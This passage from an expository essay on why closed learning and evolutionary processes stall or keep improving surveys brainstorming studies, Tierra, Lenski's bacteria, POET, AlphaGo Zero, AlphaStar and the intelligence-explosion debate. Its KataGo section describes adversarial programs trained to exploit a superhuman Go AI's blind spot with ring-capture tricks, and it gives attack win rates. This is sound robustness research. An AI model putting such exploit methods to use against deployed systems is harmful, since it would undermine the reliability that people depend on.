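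Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, tested several explanations for this loss, including laziness and fear of criticism, and found that the main cause was that only one person can talk at a time. In one experiment, they put people in separate rooms and used lights to show when somebody else was speaking. People who had to wait their turn produced about half as many ideas as people who could speak freely, even when they couldn't hear the others. The members of a group that seems to have run out of ideas may just be waiting to speak, and the group could recover if they wrote their ideas down.

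Other people's ideas can still be useful, but they can also narrow the range of ideas a group considers. In 2002 Bernard Nijstad, Stroebe and a colleague showed people ideas on a computer screen, so no one had to wait their turn. Ideas on many themes led people to cover more themes themselves, while ideas on a few themes led them to explore those themes more thoroughly. In experiments by Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith (2011), people who saw others' ideas conformed to them and considered fewer kinds of idea.

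### How more contact can cause a plateau

In Henrich's model of isolated societies, having more people to copy can only help, but when there are local peaks, it can also hurt. Suppose two people explore the row of nine positions described earlier. One is at position 3, a local peak with a height of 5, and the other is at position 6, with a height of 4. Left alone, the second person would step to position 7 and then to position 8, at height 9. But if she can see that the first person is higher, she copies him, and they both get stuck at height 5.

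*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulated this on a larger scale. It gave 100 simulated people a problem with 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on five of the others, so there were many local peaks, solutions that no single change could improve. In each round, people copied the best solution among their contacts if it beat their own. Otherwise they tried changing one choice and kept the change if it helped. When everyone could see everyone else, the average score rose fast and then stopped, because they had all copied the same early solution. When each person could see only their two immediate neighbors, good solutions spread slowly, and the group ended with a higher average. Better communication caused the plateau, and neither group received outside input.

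People don't always copy as readily as Lazer and Friedman assumed. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) had groups of 16 people search a map for oil, and the well-connected groups did better even though the map had a peak that was easy to miss. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, also used networks of 16 people and found that tight clusters led members to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. More contact may therefore help a team that lacks facts and hurt one that needs a different explanation.

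In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups*, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) gave groups a task in which the best results required combining products from different lines of work. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was most successful and soon worked along similar lines. Partly connected groups kept more variety, and some of them developed complex solutions that no fully connected group reached. Both kinds of group were the same size, and neither had outside help. At least some groups can therefore avoid a plateau without bringing anyone in, by keeping their members apart for part of the time.

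### AI tools and the range of a group's ideas

A language model can help each user and still make a group's ideas more alike, because everyone consults the same source. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, reanalyzed experiments in which some people used ChatGPT and others did not. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from people with ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of the ideas from people without it. Several ChatGPT users gave their toys the same name. The experiments used early versions of ChatGPT, so the size of the effect may be different now.

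The effect also depends on how people encounter the model's ideas. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people a mix of ideas from earlier participants and a model, then asked them to add their own. When many of the examples came from the model, the group's ideas became more diverse over time, but individual ideas were no more creative. Here the model's ideas were added to human examples, whereas the toy designers could ask a model for an answer.

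Scientific research shows a similar conflict between individual and collective gains. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI, including older machine-learning methods as well as language models, published about three times as many papers as other scientists, but the range of topics in AI-assisted research was almost 5% narrower. These methods work best where data is plentiful, so scientists who adopt them may move towards the same well-measured problems. The findings are correlations, and a field can cover fewer topics and still make faster progress on them. However, the early gains may not last, since the group that narrowed its search in Lazer and Friedman's simulation was ahead only at first.

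## From 1990: artificial evolution and self-play

The simulated people in Lazer and Friedman's study all worked on one fixed problem, so their scores had to stop rising eventually. Life on Earth, which has no fixed problem to solve, has produced new forms for billions of years, partly because each new species changes the conditions for the others. Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike processes in computers, have long tried to make one that does the same. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard and Bedau, 2019) describes its subject as "the creative production of ongoing novelty". A program that kept producing novelty by itself would be a closed process with no lasting plateau.

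### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray made one of the best-known attempts with Tierra, a program he first ran in 1990. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) objected that in most simulations of evolution, the programmer decides in advance which traits can vary and how to score them. Tierra does not score its creatures. They are short programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, much as living things compete for space and energy.

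Each run started with a single 80-instruction creature, written by hand, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The creature finds where its code begins and ends, reserves a block of memory that size, copies itself there and starts again. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper deletes creatures, starting with the oldest, but creatures whose instructions often fail are deleted sooner. Tierra also flips bits at random, so some copies differ from their parents. Almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a language with only 32 instructions in which a changed program would more often still work.

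He had designed the first creature only to copy itself, but parasites typically appeared within a few million instructions. One kind arose from a single flipped bit, which turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The creature now measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45, so its offspring lacked the copying routine and reproduced by running a neighbor's.

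Some hosts then became immune, and some parasites got around the immunity. Other creatures took over the parasites' processor time and drove them to extinction. Their descendants could reproduce only beside similar creatures, and cheats as short as 27 instructions later invaded the groups. The smallest creature had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger.

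Ray's longest runs show that a closed process can go a long time with little change and then change without outside input. When the rules favored neither large nor small creatures, those with about 80 instructions dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, depending on the run. Creatures of 400 to 800 instructions then took over within another one or two million executed instructions. An observer who stopped the slowest run after a billion would have missed this change. Larger creatures are not necessarily better, however.

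Ray called Tierra's evolution open-ended and did not report that it ran out of novelty. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* says researchers have long recognized that neither Tierra nor the similar program Avida is open-ended. The usual explanation, it says, is that creatures soon exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. The paper also estimates the complexity of 26 Tierran creatures. None scored higher than the 80-instruction ancestor, and the nine that appeared latest all scored less than two-thirds as high as the ancestor. Much of what evolved in Tierra was a way to do the same job with less code, and there is a limit to how short a program can get.

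### Comparing simulations with fossils

It is hard to judge by eye whether a simulation is still producing anything new. In 1992 Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a measure based on the idea that useful innovations last longer than useless ones. Every genotype, or every family of animals in the fossil record, gets a counter that goes up by one for each unit of time it survives. If three genotypes have lasted 10, 20 and 30 steps, the diversity is 3, the total activity is 60, and the mean activity is 20.

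Some genotypes last a long time by luck. To allow for this, Bedau and Packard's method pairs a simulation with a "neutral shadow", which has the same number of births, deaths and mutations, but in which the creatures that reproduce and die are picked at random. The method counts activity as evidence of adaptation only when it exceeds the shadow's.

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) applied these measures to two simulations and to fossils. Total activity kept rising only in the fossil record. One of the simulations, Bugs, has an obvious ceiling. Its agents find food on three-by-three blocks of squares, and the best strategies cycle through the squares of a block, so no strategy can use more than nine squares.

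A year later, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, sorted evolving systems into those with no adaptive activity, bounded activity and unbounded activity. They tested Echo, John Holland's model in which agents fight, trade and mate, across a wide range of settings. Its activity was always absent or bounded. Two fossil collections, the larger with 7,111 families, fell into the unbounded class because the number of families kept growing while new ones continued to appear and survive. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Bedau also applied the statistics to Tierra, which did not reach the unbounded class either.

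These results are less conclusive than they seem. Recent rocks contain more fossils that people can study, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. The word "bounded" is also misleading, because under the 1998 definition a quantity is unbounded only if it keeps growing roughly in proportion to time or faster. A quantity that rises forever, but more and more slowly, counts as bounded even though it never reaches a plateau.

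The biosphere is also far larger than any of these simulations, and it is not closed, since it receives sunlight and its climate changes. The fossils therefore can't show whether evolution would continue if nothing changed from outside.

### Bacteria in a constant environment

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that comes close to such a world. He started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Each day, researchers move 1% of every population into fresh liquid with a fixed amount of glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the food runs out. The glucose is outside input, but it is the same every day, so it brings no new problems or ideas. Every 500 generations, researchers freeze a sample, which they can later thaw and grow in competition with its descendants.

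*What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that fitness rose in steps during roughly the first 2,000 generations because individual mutations had large benefits. Each flat stretch ended when a new mutation arose within the population. Later gains were much smaller, and the curve seemed to be approaching a limit.

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Lenski and a colleague fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. In both, *w* is average fitness, measured as growth rate relative to the ancestor in direct competition, and *t* is the number of generations:

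curve with a ceiling: *w* = 1 + 0.7007 × *t*/(*t* + 4,431)

power law: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950.

In the first equation, the fraction approaches 1 as *t* grows, so fitness can never exceed 1.7007. The second, which has the form (*bt* + 1)^*a*, has no maximum, but fitness rises more and more slowly. Once *t* is large, each doubling of the number of generations raises fitness by only about 7%.

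Both curves fit the existing data well, but when Wiser and colleagues fitted them to the first 20,000 generations alone, only the power law accurately predicted the later measurements. The curve with a ceiling consistently predicted too little improvement, because under that curve a slowdown means that improvement is nearing a limit.

A simple model of the bacteria gives a reason to expect a power law. Helpful mutations arise in different lineages at the same time and compete, so some are lost. A mutation also tends to help less when the bacterium carrying it is already fit. Both effects slow progress as fitness rises, but neither sets a maximum.

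Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested the curves on 10,000 generations that had not been used to fit them (*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, 2015). They ran more than 1,100 competitions between nine of the populations and a common opponent, a strain from generation 40,000, so they measured the gain since that generation rather than the total.

| | Curve with a ceiling | Power law | Measured |
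|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness at 40,000 generations | 1.631 | 1.660 | – |
| Fitness at 60,000 generations | 1.653 | 1.725 | – |
| Gain between them | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

If the first curve gave the right fitness for generation 40,000, a gain of 5.1% would bring fitness to 1.71, above that curve's ceiling. Someone could fit a new curve with a higher ceiling, and no finite experiment can rule out such a ceiling. But a researcher who declared a permanent plateau when progress slowed would have been wrong, because fitness kept rising for at least 40,000 more generations.

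One of the twelve populations also underwent a larger change. After more than 30,000 generations, it evolved the ability to eat citrate, which the ancestor could not use as food in these conditions. The citrate had been in the liquid from the start, and nothing from outside guided the bacteria towards using it.

When Benjamin Good and colleagues sequenced the populations' DNA in 2017, they found that most populations had split into lineages that lived side by side for thousands of generations. The bacteria were therefore adapting partly to one another, which created new problems for them even though the laboratory kept the conditions it supplied constant. The experiment continues at the University of Texas and has passed 80,000 generations.

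### Rewarding difference instead of success

A search program can stall because its score leads it the wrong way. In a maze, a robot rewarded for getting close to the exit may drive into a dead end beside the exit and stay there, because every way out of the dead end first takes it farther from the exit. In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the score. It measures how far each robot ends up from the nearest places earlier robots reached, and breeds from the robots that ended up somewhere new.

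*Abandoning Objectives* (2011) reports that evolution solved a hard maze in 3 of 40 runs when it rewarded closeness to the exit, while novelty search solved it in 39. Neither method received outside help. In the nine-position example, a climber using novelty search would leave the local peak at position 3 for positions 4 and 5 only because it had not visited them, and would eventually reach position 8.

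Novelty search works when the range of possible behaviors is manageable. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the maze's outer wall, robots could wander off into endless empty space, and the search rarely found the exit. A person also has to decide which differences count. If they choose the robot's final position, the search has nothing left to reward once robots have ended up everywhere they can reach.

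*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and Clune, 2019) introduced a system that invents new tasks instead of training on a fixed one. POET maintains a population of obstacle courses, each paired with a program that learns to walk across it on two legs.

1. It makes random changes to courses that their walkers can handle, discards new courses that are too easy or too hard, and keeps the most novel of the rest.
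2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a walker if a copy of another one does better.

The third step lets a skill learned on one course solve a problem on another. For example, keeping one leg raised wastes a walker's energy on flat ground but helps it step over tall stumps.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this history of other courses mattered. New walkers were trained directly on 15 courses that an improved version of POET had created and solved, using the same computing power. Direct training solved some courses from early in the runs but none of the late ones. Starting on flat ground and gradually raising the obstacles also did much worse than POET on the later courses. The training method and computing power were the same, so the order of the problems can determine whether a process gets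 stuck. But the comparison favors POET because it had already solved the courses. The test doesn't show that POET could learn to solve a difficult course that someone else had chosen.

POET also reached a plateau. Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that POET eventually solved, leaving out any that had been too easy or too hard for every walker up to then. In the original version, the count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds, because it described a course with a few numbers, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, and ran out of new combinations. The enhanced version draws the ground with a small neural network that can grow more complicated, so in principle it can draw any landscape. Its count was still rising when the runs ended after 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

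Growth slowed slightly after 30,000 rounds because harder courses took longer to learn. Wang and colleagues expect the count to flatten eventually, since a walker can physically cross only so many kinds of ground. People overcame the first plateau by changing the representation, as Lenat had done when he divided up EURISKO's slots.

Nobody had solved the general problem by 2024. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) suggested that the difficulty of producing continuing open-ended evolution points to serious gaps in our understanding of natural evolution. Since then, much of the work has used language models to decide what is worth trying. In OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor and colleagues presented in 2025, language models write the code for new tasks and judge whether people would find them interesting. This removes the need to define novelty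 by hand, but the process starts with what the models learned from a huge amount of human writing. The published runs produced a few hundred tasks at most, too few to show where the supply of new tasks would end.

In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a computer's memory. Each new program had to beat all its predecessors. The programs kept getting better against human-written opponents they had not faced in training, but separate runs converged on similar behavior, so a process can improve general skill without producing open-ended novelty.

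### AlphaGo Zero

In self-play, a system's opponents are copies of itself, so they get harder to beat as it improves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go this way, without any human games. For a given position, its neural network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to examine about 1,600 continuations. This search usually finds a better move than the network would pick on its own.

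Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B 10%. The search follows A for several moves, finds that A loses a group of stones, and then mostly explores B, which the program plays. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to favor B in such positions and to bring its estimates in line with the game results. The next search starts from better guesses, and the cycle repeats.

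In this loop, search improves the generator's proposals, and the final score corrects the evaluator's estimates. The score is an independent check because it depends only on the stones and the rules. DeepMind supplied the exact rules at the start, along with the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. The results of the games were not outside input, because they followed from the rules, as a proof checker's verdicts do.

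AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. Scientific American compares this to a lifetime of human improvement. A larger network trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. Without search, that network was rated only 3,055, which means much of the strength came from searching during the game.

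The rating rose steeply at first and then more slowly, but it was still rising late in training. Perfect play sets an upper limit on the rating, but DeepMind ended the runs after 3 and 40 days, so we do not know where the method would have stopped improving.

DeepMind also trained a similar network to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Human games were clearly unnecessary and would have given the program a head start of less than a day. Few processes have a test of success as clear as winning or losing a game, and language models that train on their own answers usually lack one.

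### Why AlphaStar needed human games

DeepMind's next large project, AlphaStar (2019), played StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. A player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Random variation rarely finds a good strategy, because one may require many preparations that use up resources and bring no benefit until all of them are complete. In Go, by contrast, even a game between two random players shows which moves gained territory.

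DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 human games, which made it better than about 84% of players. In later training, it received a bonus for constructing buildings and units in the same order as human players. This kept it from abandoning strategies before it had learned to use them well. Versions trained without human games were much weaker after the same amount of training. The games thus saved a lot of time, but AlphaStar might have found the strategies without them in a longer run.

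OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in the same year, learned without examples of human play. But its programmers built human knowledge of the game into its training by rewarding many intermediate achievements and scripting some decisions, such as which items to buy.

Self-play can also go in circles, like those among EURISKO's fleets, and human games did not solve this problem. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a program that starts with A and trains only against itself will learn C, then B, then A again, even though each new strategy beats the previous one.

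DeepMind addressed this problem by training AlphaStar in a league. Its main programs played against many earlier versions of themselves, so they couldn't lose the ability to beat an old strategy. The league also contained "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the main programs even if they played badly against other opponents. The exploiters provided some of the benefit of an outside critic, although they were part of the system. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

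### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, was trained with a version of AlphaGo Zero's method, but without such a league. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary program trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late.

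The adversary was otherwise a poor Go player, but it won even when KataGo examined up to ten million continuations per move. Searching further did not help because KataGo misjudged the positions it reached. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, and online players found more versions of it. People can also explain to a beginner how to defend against it.

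KataGo had not plateaued by its usual measures, because its general strength was still rising. Self-play had produced too few positions that exposed this fault. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with rings, some of which players had sent in. This fixed the weakness against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the repaired versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). In the table below, search per move is roughly the number of continuations KataGo examined.

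| KataGo version | Adversary's method | Search per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | new form of ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | new form of ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | trick involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The developers had added positions from two of the new attacks to KataGo's training before the May 2024 version, but a variant still won most of its games against that version. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. The final KataGo beat all eight earlier adversaries. But the ninth won 42% of games against it at the highest level of search, and a new adversary won 81% at a lower level after less than 5% as much training as KataGo. The differences between the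 rings are trivial to a person, so KataGo seems to have learned each example without learning the general idea.

Tseng and colleagues suspected that the cause was KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small patches. They trained a professional-level program with a different type, called a transformer, and it lost to rings too. That leaves self-play as a likely cause. If a program's only opponent shares its blind spot, the opponent never exploits it, so training doesn't correct it. This explanation was plausible but unproven, since nobody had compared KataGo with an otherwise identical program trained against a varied league from the start.

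The input that exposed the fault came from outside KataGo, but it didn't have to come from a person. The adversary found the ring using only the rules and games against a frozen copy of KataGo. A larger system containing both programs could therefore have discovered the weakness by itself. Correcting it was harder, and nine rounds against a dedicated opponent were not enough.

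## From 2008: the argument over whether thinking is enough

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued against the sudden intelligence explosion that some futurists expected. In his essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that anyone who thinks cleverly enough about a problem can solve it. He used examples such as how a cell ages, which can't be worked out from a list of rules the way the winner of a Go game can.

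Kelly accepted that machines would probably become smarter than people, but he expected little to change the day after they did. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking about it. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. A simulated cell can run faster, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells.

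This argument claims both that some answers depend on data nobody has and that the data arrive slowly. *Think Twice* (2013), a published reply, accepts that science needs experiments but disputes how many a better thinker would need and how long they would have to take.

### Ten experiments instead of a thousand

According to *Think Twice*, a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. The essay gives no example, so here is one. Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain kind of cell, and that each test takes a month. A scientist who tests the compounds one after another may need 999 tests, or 83 years. A cleverer scientist numbers the compounds from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose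 second digit is 1, and so on. She runs all ten tests at once. A month later, she can read the deadly compound's number in binary, with a 1 for each mixture that killed the cells and a 0 for each that didn't.

No intelligence could do it with nine such tests, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible patterns. Shortening the month would require finding a faster test. Better thinking can therefore greatly reduce the outside input a problem needs, but only down to a minimum that depends on the problem. The example is also unusually simple, because ten mixtures would not be enough if the compounds acted only in combination.

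*Think Twice* suggests running experiments in parallel and making them smaller. It describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. Both methods still depend on outside input but get it faster.

The essay also tries to show that people can draw conclusions from surprisingly little information. In one study, half the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to specify. But they had seen Napoleon before and only had to pick him out from the faces they already knew, so much of the information they used was knowledge they started with.

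Kelly quoted and mocked a prediction that a new superintelligence would solve protein folding within hours. That prediction has since partly come true. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them, which saved researchers many experiments. It had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. AlphaFold 2 got far more out of those measurements than people had, but it could not have been trained without them.

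### What calculation cannot add

Information theory gives Kelly's point an exact form. Its founder, Claude Shannon, measured information in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let *X* be a fact about the world, *Y* the data someone has, and *Z* anything they calculate from *Y* alone. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the average number of bits that *Y* provides about *X*. Mathematicians call this the data processing inequality.

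A similar limit applies to single objects. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program *f* turns *x* into a new text *f*(*x*), then

*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*,

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on the text. One way to print the new text is to print the old one and run *f* on it, so the new text can't be much more complex than the two together.

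Coin tosses illustrate the first limit. Suppose that *X* is a coin's chance of landing heads, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, and *Y* is the result of 100 tosses. If 55 are heads, the best estimate of *X* is about 0.55, with a typical error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 0.05. The order of the heads and tails adds no information about *X*, so no amount of further study of the list would improve the estimate without more tosses.

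| Tosses | Typical error for a nearly fair coin | Average information about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 2.7 bits |
| 400 | 0.025 | 3.7 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 6.0 bits |

Chess endgames are different because the rules determine the result of every position. For more than a century, players believed that a king and knight could hold off a king and two bishops by reaching a defensive formation. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a computer to check every possible position. Such a program marks all the checkmates and then works backward. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. When it can mark no more positions, the rest are draws. Thompson found that the bishops nearly always win, although it can take them 66 moves.

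Neither limit forbids this. Thompson's table contains only information already in the rules, yet people who knew the rules had been wrong for generations. By 2012, researchers in Moscow had produced tables for all endings with up to seven pieces. The tables fill about 140 terabytes, but their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because a short program could reproduce them all.

Kelly's examples fall between the coin and the endgame. If existing data fit two theories of subatomic particles equally well, physicists need a new measurement to choose between them. Fusion is closer to the endgame, since physicists know the equations that govern plasma but cannot solve them accurately enough to design a reactor by calculation alone. Aging has elements of both. The chemistry of a cell follows known laws, but nobody can deduce from those laws which molecules a cell contains, because that was determined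 by evolution.

### Reasoners with limited computing power

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply this puzzle to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. AlphaZero received no human games, and both the rules and the training method are short. By Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures, it therefore learned almost nothing, yet it became superhuman. They trace the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power, and so would find nothing surprising in a chess endgame.

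They propose a measure called epiplexity for observers whose time is limited. Consider every program *P* that can predict some data *X* within the time available, and choose the one that minimizes

length of *P* + average of log₂(1/*P*(*X*)).

The second term is the number of bits needed to record what the program failed to predict. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and it measures how much structure the observer can learn. The second term for that program measures how much still looks random.

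Suppose the data are a million bits long, and an observer has three programs to choose from.

| Program | Length in bits | Bits left to record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 |
| Uses recurring patterns | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 |
| Recomputes the data exactly, but takes a century | 500 | 0 | 500 |

An observer with unlimited time would choose the 500-bit program and find very little to learn, while one with only a day would choose the 20,000-bit program and learn a great deal of structure from the same data. In the Game of Life, for example, a few rules for switching squares on and off produce small shapes that travel across the grid. Someone who cannot simulate every square can still learn how the shapes behave.

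The order in which a learner sees the data can also affect what it learns, although the order doesn't change the total Shannon information. Finzi and colleagues note that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse. This fits the results from POET, whose walkers learned some obstacle courses only after learning others.

But more computing does not always give a learner more to learn. A strong pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret number into a long string that no one can distinguish from coin tosses in a realistic amount of time. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a string has almost no epiplexity. They also caution that learning more structure does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

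How much a program can learn from data also depends on what it already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a program that learns about market crises from a simulator. If the program also receives the simulator's code, the amount it can learn from the simulated crises may collapse when running the code takes little compute. The rules of chess are also a complete description, but nobody has enough computing power to work out all their consequences, so AlphaZero still had plenty to learn even though it knew the rules.

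The information limits therefore do not show that a closed process must soon reach a plateau. It can keep learning as long as it has enough computing resources to work out new consequences of what it started with, but it cannot calculate its way to a missing measurement. Nobody has used epiplexity to predict when a self-improving system would stop improving.

### Whether one mind could pull ahead

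The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a small group could get far ahead by improving its own tools. He and Yudkowsky debated this in late 2008 in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better tools until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

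Hanson argued that Engelbart's tools had not made his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's team is only one example, and the loss of funding cut the experiment short. Still, the team had worked for years with tools far ahead of their time, and Hanson's explanation fits what happened.

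Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its own methods of thinking. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a thousand neutrons dwindle to two or three after 10,000 rounds if each leads to an average of 0.9994 new ones, but grow to about 400,000 if the average is 1.0006. Yudkowsky therefore expected a self-improving AI either to stall almost at once or to improve explosively, with only a narrow range in between. He thought EURISKO stalled because its ability was far below that of the person who built it. On this view, a system on a plateau needs more ability, which its programmers must supply until it can improve without them.

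His main evidence was that evolution got from apes to humans without running into diminishing returns. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people can do vastly more than chimpanzees. But every change to the brain was tested in animals that had to survive. This history suggests that better brains can bring large returns, but it isn't evidence that a brain could have improved itself without such tests.

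Hanson instead drew the lesson from EURISKO that Lenat himself had drawn. Lenat decided that programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and spent decades on Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was storing words it did not understand. Later language models give each side some support. They acquired their abilities from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Lenat's emphasis on knowledge, but they learned from that writing without people entering it fact by fact.

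In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet extended the case against a lone self-improving mind in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a brain cannot become much more intelligent by itself. Most of what people can do is stored outside their heads, in language, books and tools. Chollet also pointed out that science already improves its own methods. In his view, it still advances at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

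Yudkowsky answered that one mind can still be much better than another across a wide range of environments. Human brains evolved long before spacecraft existed, yet people have walked on the Moon. He had made a related point in the debate with Hanson, that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, however many signs they train it to hold up. This is a good reply to the idea that the environment accounts for most of what a mind can achieve, since a better brain gets more out of the same surroundings, but it doesn't show that such a brain could do without them.

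Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) share some of Chollet's doubts in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the image of a single mind bootstrapping itself "almost certainly wrong" and expect machine intelligence to grow through many interacting minds. Even if they are right, that growth might still need outside input, because a million AI agents that talk only to one another would still be a closed process.

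### Slowing down without stopping

The philosopher David Thorstad is skeptical for a different reason. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the predicted growth is implausibly fast. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom have not provided it. Chalmers, for example, defends his proportionality thesis by comparing the computer pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Even if a small difference in ability had a large effect in that case, Turing worked at the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available.

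Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research in constant prices produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He also expects physical limits and bottlenecks to slow AI down. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. The same arithmetic applies to Kelly's point about calendar time. A ten-month project with nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for cells to grow will still take a month, however fast the thinker, unless someone finds a quicker experiment.

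Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker because it depends on the choice of scale. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But the usual chess rating scale is logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected score ratio against a fixed opponent by ten. Measured by that ratio, the same improvement is exponential.

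Falling research productivity doesn't have to stop progress either. Thorstad himself reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 from 1971 to 2014, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because companies put in far more money and labor. AI systems that do research could provide a similar increase in labor, and researchers have recently built growth models of AI research to estimate whether that would be enough to offset falling productivity.

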